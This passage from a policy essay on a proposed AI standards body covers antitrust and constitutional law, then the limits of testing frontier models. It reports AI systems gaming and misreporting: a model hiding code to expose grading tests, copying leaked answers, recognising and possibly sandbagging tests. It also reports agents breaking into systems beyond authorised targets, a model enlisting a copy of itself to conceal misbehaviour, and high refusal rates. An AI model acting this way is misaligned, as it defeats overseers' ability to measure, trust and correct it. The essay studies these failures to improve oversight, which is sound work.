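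Formal supervision, by contrast, can protect a private body from antitrust claims, as two cases about the New York Stock Exchange show. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker, without giving him a reason or a hearing. No agency had power to review the order, and the Court let his antitrust claim succeed. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), investors challenged the exchange's fixed commissions, which would normally be illegal price-fixing. The Court held the exchange immune because Congress had given the SEC power over commission rates and the SEC had actively used it. A body like Hassabis's would have the best protection if a statute gave an agency similar power over its rules and the agency reviewed them in practice.

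Existing law may offer a temporary substitute. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet certain threats to national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement get a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Officials would have to approve an AI agreement and supervise its meetings, so the arrangement would come close to the waiver Amodei wanted, if the government were willing to use section 708.

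### *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*

When the government gives a private body power over an industry, the Constitution requires a public authority to remain in charge. *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) applied this principle to FINRA, the organisation Hassabis used as his model. A FINRA panel had ordered the expulsion of Alpine, a Utah brokerage, for violations that included misusing customers' money and securities. The panel had also told Alpine to stop certain practices while it appealed. FINRA later accused Alpine of ignoring that instruction and began a fast-track case. If FINRA won, it could expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

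A federal appeals court in Washington ordered FINRA not to expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for requesting a review had passed. Because FINRA membership is compulsory, expulsion would probably have put the firm out of business before the SEC could consider an appeal. The court thought Alpine was likely to show that a private organisation could not hold such power by itself. The ruling was preliminary and did not take away FINRA's power to investigate, fine or write rules. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

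A public agency needs control over a private body's rules as well as its punishments. In 2022 another appeals court struck down the law that empowered a private horse racing authority, because the FTC could reject the authority's rules only if they were inconsistent with the statute and could not change them on policy grounds. About six weeks later, Congress gave the FTC the power to change the rules. An AI law would invite the same challenge if it let a private body write safety tests but gave the supervising agency no power to change them.

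*Alpine* would not restrict SAFA as its founders reportedly planned it, because SAFA's power would come from contracts, not from the government. SAFA could expel a member without anyone's approval, though the member might sue for breach of contract or under antitrust law. The ruling matters much more for the mandatory phase of Hassabis's proposal. Suppose his proposed standards body failed Alder's new model, which kept it off the American market. Alder could argue that the decision should have no effect until a public agency had reviewed it. If the law let Alder release the model during that review, a dangerous model could do harm before the review ended. A better arrangement would let the standards body report an urgent danger to the supervising agency, which could order a short halt under its own authority and then review the evidence by a fixed deadline.

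## Can frontier models be tested to a common standard yet?

If a standards body kept a model off the market, the developer could ask the supervising agency, and perhaps a court, to examine the test behind the decision. To defend that decision, the body would need a defined danger, a test that measures it, a procedure that other testers can repeat and a threshold score. The Council on Foreign Relations article discussed earlier listed measurement as an unresolved question, and test results from 2025 and 2026 mostly support that view.

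### Defining the danger

A definition is good enough for testing if two people watching the same model would agree on whether the danger occurred. "Entered a computer without permission" is much clearer than "adds to the harm from cyberattacks", which is too vague because it depends on what attackers could have done without the model.

OpenAI built a test for unauthorised access after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Testers give a model a difficult or impossible task and record whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, never did. But OpenAI wrote and ran the test itself and published the result when it launched Astra, so an outside body should try other tasks before relying on the result.

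The test also covers only what a model tends to do by itself. A pass mark for misuse has to be based on how much the model could help someone who wants to cause harm. In biology, testers can't let novices try to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use substitutes such as the Virology Capabilities Test described earlier. A high score shows that the model knows things a novice would need, but someone still has to estimate how much that knowledge would help, and experts may disagree.

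### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of reasoning benchmarks, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another. The games have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, but the results show how much a score can depend on procedure.

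The difference came from the harness, the software that passes a task to the model and carries out its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions, using features OpenAI designed. In that harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard one. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

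Both scores are useful. The standard harness lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other score shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. The problem is that many news reports mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9 percent, achieved with its maker's tools, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison.

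OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra's launch. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and long sessions were condensed.

A developer would want the harness that gives its model the highest score on a puzzle benchmark but the lowest on a test of dangerous capability, so a standards body could not leave the choice to the developer. If the body required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 percent on a hacking test, a gap like Astra's would mean that the choice of harness determined whether the rule applied. Attackers will use the best tools they can find, so the body should base its safety decisions on the strongest set-up available and keep a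 standard one for comparisons.

### How to count cheating

METR (2026) had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol in its June evaluation. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

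METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
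|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a rule required stronger security for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but covered under either of the others. Even under the usual method, the confidence interval includes 24 hours.

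Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants to know how much honest work a model can do. A safety tester might be more interested in the cheating, since a model that can get around the limits of a test may also be able to escape a test environment. A standards body could defend counting cheating either way if it decided before seeing the results. It would also have to standardize the wording of the instructions, because METR thinks wording affects how often a model cheats.

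METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable expert judgement, but another evaluator could not have reproduced it by applying a threshold to METR's own score.

### Broken questions and leaked answers

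Some tests mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified, which developers have widely used to report coding ability, contains 500 real software problems and uses hidden tests to check whether a model has fixed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16 percent of the benchmark. In one case, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned.

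OpenAI also found that models had already seen some of the answers, because the problems came from public code that developers use for training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Supervised AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

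The best models had passed 80.3 percent of these tasks, or about 587. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken ones. Some of those solutions may have been correct, while others may have passed because the tests were too lax or the model had found the answer elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

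OpenAI uses benchmark results in its safety decisions, so these faults matter beyond coding. Coding should also be one of the easier skills to test, because testers can run the code to check whether it works, which they can't do with advice about growing a virus.

### Models that recognise a test

A sound test may still fail to predict how a model will behave in real use, because frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. A model might behave better during a test, or deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also misbehave in a simulation because its actions there have no consequences.

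*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) cites two measurements from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent over its training. IAPS's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* credits OpenAI, Apollo and Anthropic with showing that frontier models can very reliably distinguish tests from real use.

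For their own experiment, Li and colleagues collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of people using models for real work. They showed the records to 12 models and asked them up to five questions about where each record came from. They calculated how often a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the newest model in each closed-model family scored highest within that family.

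These scores also depend on the procedure. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the ones that worked best for each, lowered some scores by up to eight points. The results also varied depending on which company's model had produced the real-world records. And a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working on a task.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of being tested in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models, all much smaller than the frontier ones. Each model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones,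 yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness. The internal activity barely predicted which answers would show awareness. The paper also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

A bad result is therefore more trustworthy than a good one. If a model gives a tester working instructions for something dangerous, the danger is real whether or not the model recognised the test, but the tester learns less if it refuses or fails. METR reasoned similarly about Sol. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly easy to see, and wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

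### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of common testing in 2025. In June and early July, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published their findings on 27 August. They ran the tests through public APIs, and each relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A Claude-based agent held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, trying to draw out flattery, help with crimes, attempts at self-preservation and other bad behaviour. Another Claude model scored the results. In a separate test, models had to carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it.

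OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks, avoided making up facts, avoided scheming, and followed their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them.

Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse, including planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Claude models were very good at following the right instructions but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts.

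The companies found useful weaknesses in each other's models, but neither claimed that the results supported a precise ranking. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and the software did not preserve the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models between turns. A similar limitation later reduced Astra's performance in ARC Prize's standard harness. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 percent of conversations, and Anthropic thought its set-up was almost certainly the reason. OpenAI's automatic grader also made errors, and when OpenAI accounted for them, Claude's score on one jailbreak test rose to about the same level as o3's.

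Limited access also restricted what Anthropic could test. It could not use tests that required the models' private reasoning, and its tools did not work with o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. Bowman and colleagues thought such exercises took too much organising to become a large part of Anthropic's testing, and suggested that companies publish their test materials instead. OpenAI wanted more standardised testing software. A joint body could provide both the materials and the software without first agreeing on a pass mark.

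### The 30-day window and secret tests

Hassabis's plan would give a standards body up to 30 days with a model before release, which is plenty of time to run existing tests. Anthropic's automated investigations in the 2025 exercise took about half an hour each, so the 50 it ran on each model would take about 25 hours one after another.

Checking the results and the tests takes longer. OpenAI and Anthropic published more than six weeks after they finished testing, although they may have been in no hurry. For the SWE-bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks. If a standards body discovered on day 20 that a third of its hacking test was broken, it would have to rely on bad evidence or ask for more time. It should audit its tests before any developer submits a model.

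Even a much longer testing period would not show that a model was hiding nothing. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are just getting better at evading the developer's monitoring, because establishing this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would be better placed to check.

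The leaked SWE-bench answers are a strong argument for keeping tests secret, as Hassabis proposed and as MLCommons already does with half of its AILuminate prompts. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find broken questions. A secret test with as many faults as SWE-bench Pro might fail safe models, or pass dangerous ones, for a long time before anyone noticed. A standards body could pay independent reviewers to check secret questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish each test when retiring it.

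It is also hard to keep test questions secret if the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can record every question. The standards body would need to run the model itself or have a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions. Neither measure would stop a model from recognising a new test by its style.

### Which standards could be written now

Incident reports concern events that have already happened, so rules for them do not depend on predicting what a model might do. The rules could require a report whenever an agent enters a system without permission, including during internal testing. The report would state what the agent did, which controls failed, who was affected and whether the model tried to hide its actions. OpenAI already shared incidents with METR during the evaluation of Sol, including some in which the model tried to get another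 copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

A standard for evaluator access could start from what METR received. OpenAI gave it the final version and a "railfree" version of Sol, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness and answers to questions about risk. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its report. METR had accepted the same terms for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

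METR said OpenAI's review of its report on Sol had not changed the report's conclusions. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. A shared standard could make METR's level of access the minimum and limit the developer's review to trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

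Auditors could qualify by meeting conflict-of-interest rules and passing a practical exam. For example, examiners could give each applicant a model with a planted flaw and a benchmark with known errors, then count how many of the problems the applicant found. An applicant that missed most of them would be a poor choice of auditor, even if experts still disagreed about what makes a model safe.

Security practice is also ready for a common standard, because developers can borrow from ordinary computer security. An auditor can check who has access to a model's parameters, whether a test computer meant to be isolated can reach the internet, and whether anyone is monitoring at night. A body could also require developers to report the harness, the reasoning effort and the rule for counting cheating with every published score.

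These standards would make accidents easier to investigate and test results easier to compare, but they would not keep a dangerous model off the market.

It would be premature to certify that a model is aligned, or to approve a release because a model scored below a fixed number on one benchmark. Fixed scores are safer for choosing which models to examine, because wrongly selecting a model leads only to an unnecessary examination. The body could use each model's highest score across several set-ups to avoid missing a model that should be examined. It could also act on a specific danger before it had a general pass mark. If testers got a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, they could report the finding and ask the developer to fix it.

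Developers that would prefer no limits benefit from waiting for better tests, so the body should say in advance what evidence it would need to accept a pass mark. It might require two independent teams to reach the same verdict on at least 19 of 20 models, including some in which researchers had deliberately hidden dangerous abilities. This would also help define "effective and robust", the condition that Hassabis says the assessment must meet before it becomes compulsory but does not define.

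### The comparison with medicine and aviation

Supporters of an early pass mark can reply that regulators of medicine and aviation set requirements before measurement was perfect. In 1937 an American medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Historians often call a trial published in 1948 the first modern randomised one, and in 1962 Congress began requiring proof from controlled studies that drugs worked.

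This history is a good argument against leaving developers to decide for themselves until the science matures. It gives less support to a numerical pass mark, because drug officials in 1938 had no single score to apply. They read the evidence for each drug, and a company could start selling it after 60 days unless the officials objected. An AI body could work similarly, with experts weighing several kinds of evidence and giving written reasons for objecting to a release.

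Aviation shows the danger of trusting an immature test. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had a British certificate of airworthiness, but two Comets broke up in flight in 1954 because of metal fatigue. The company had pressurised a test section of the cabin thousands of times, which seemed to show that the cabin would last. But it had earlier put the same section under such heavy pressure that the metal became more resistant to fatigue than the metal in an ordinary Comet.

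After authorities grounded the Comet airliners, investigators pressurised a whole aircraft in a water tank until it failed, and engineers used what they learned to make later aircraft safer. AI testers can learn from failures too, but a model may detect that it is being tested, and new frontier models arrive every few months. A mistaken pass would do the most lasting harm if the model had open weights, because nobody could withdraw it from use.
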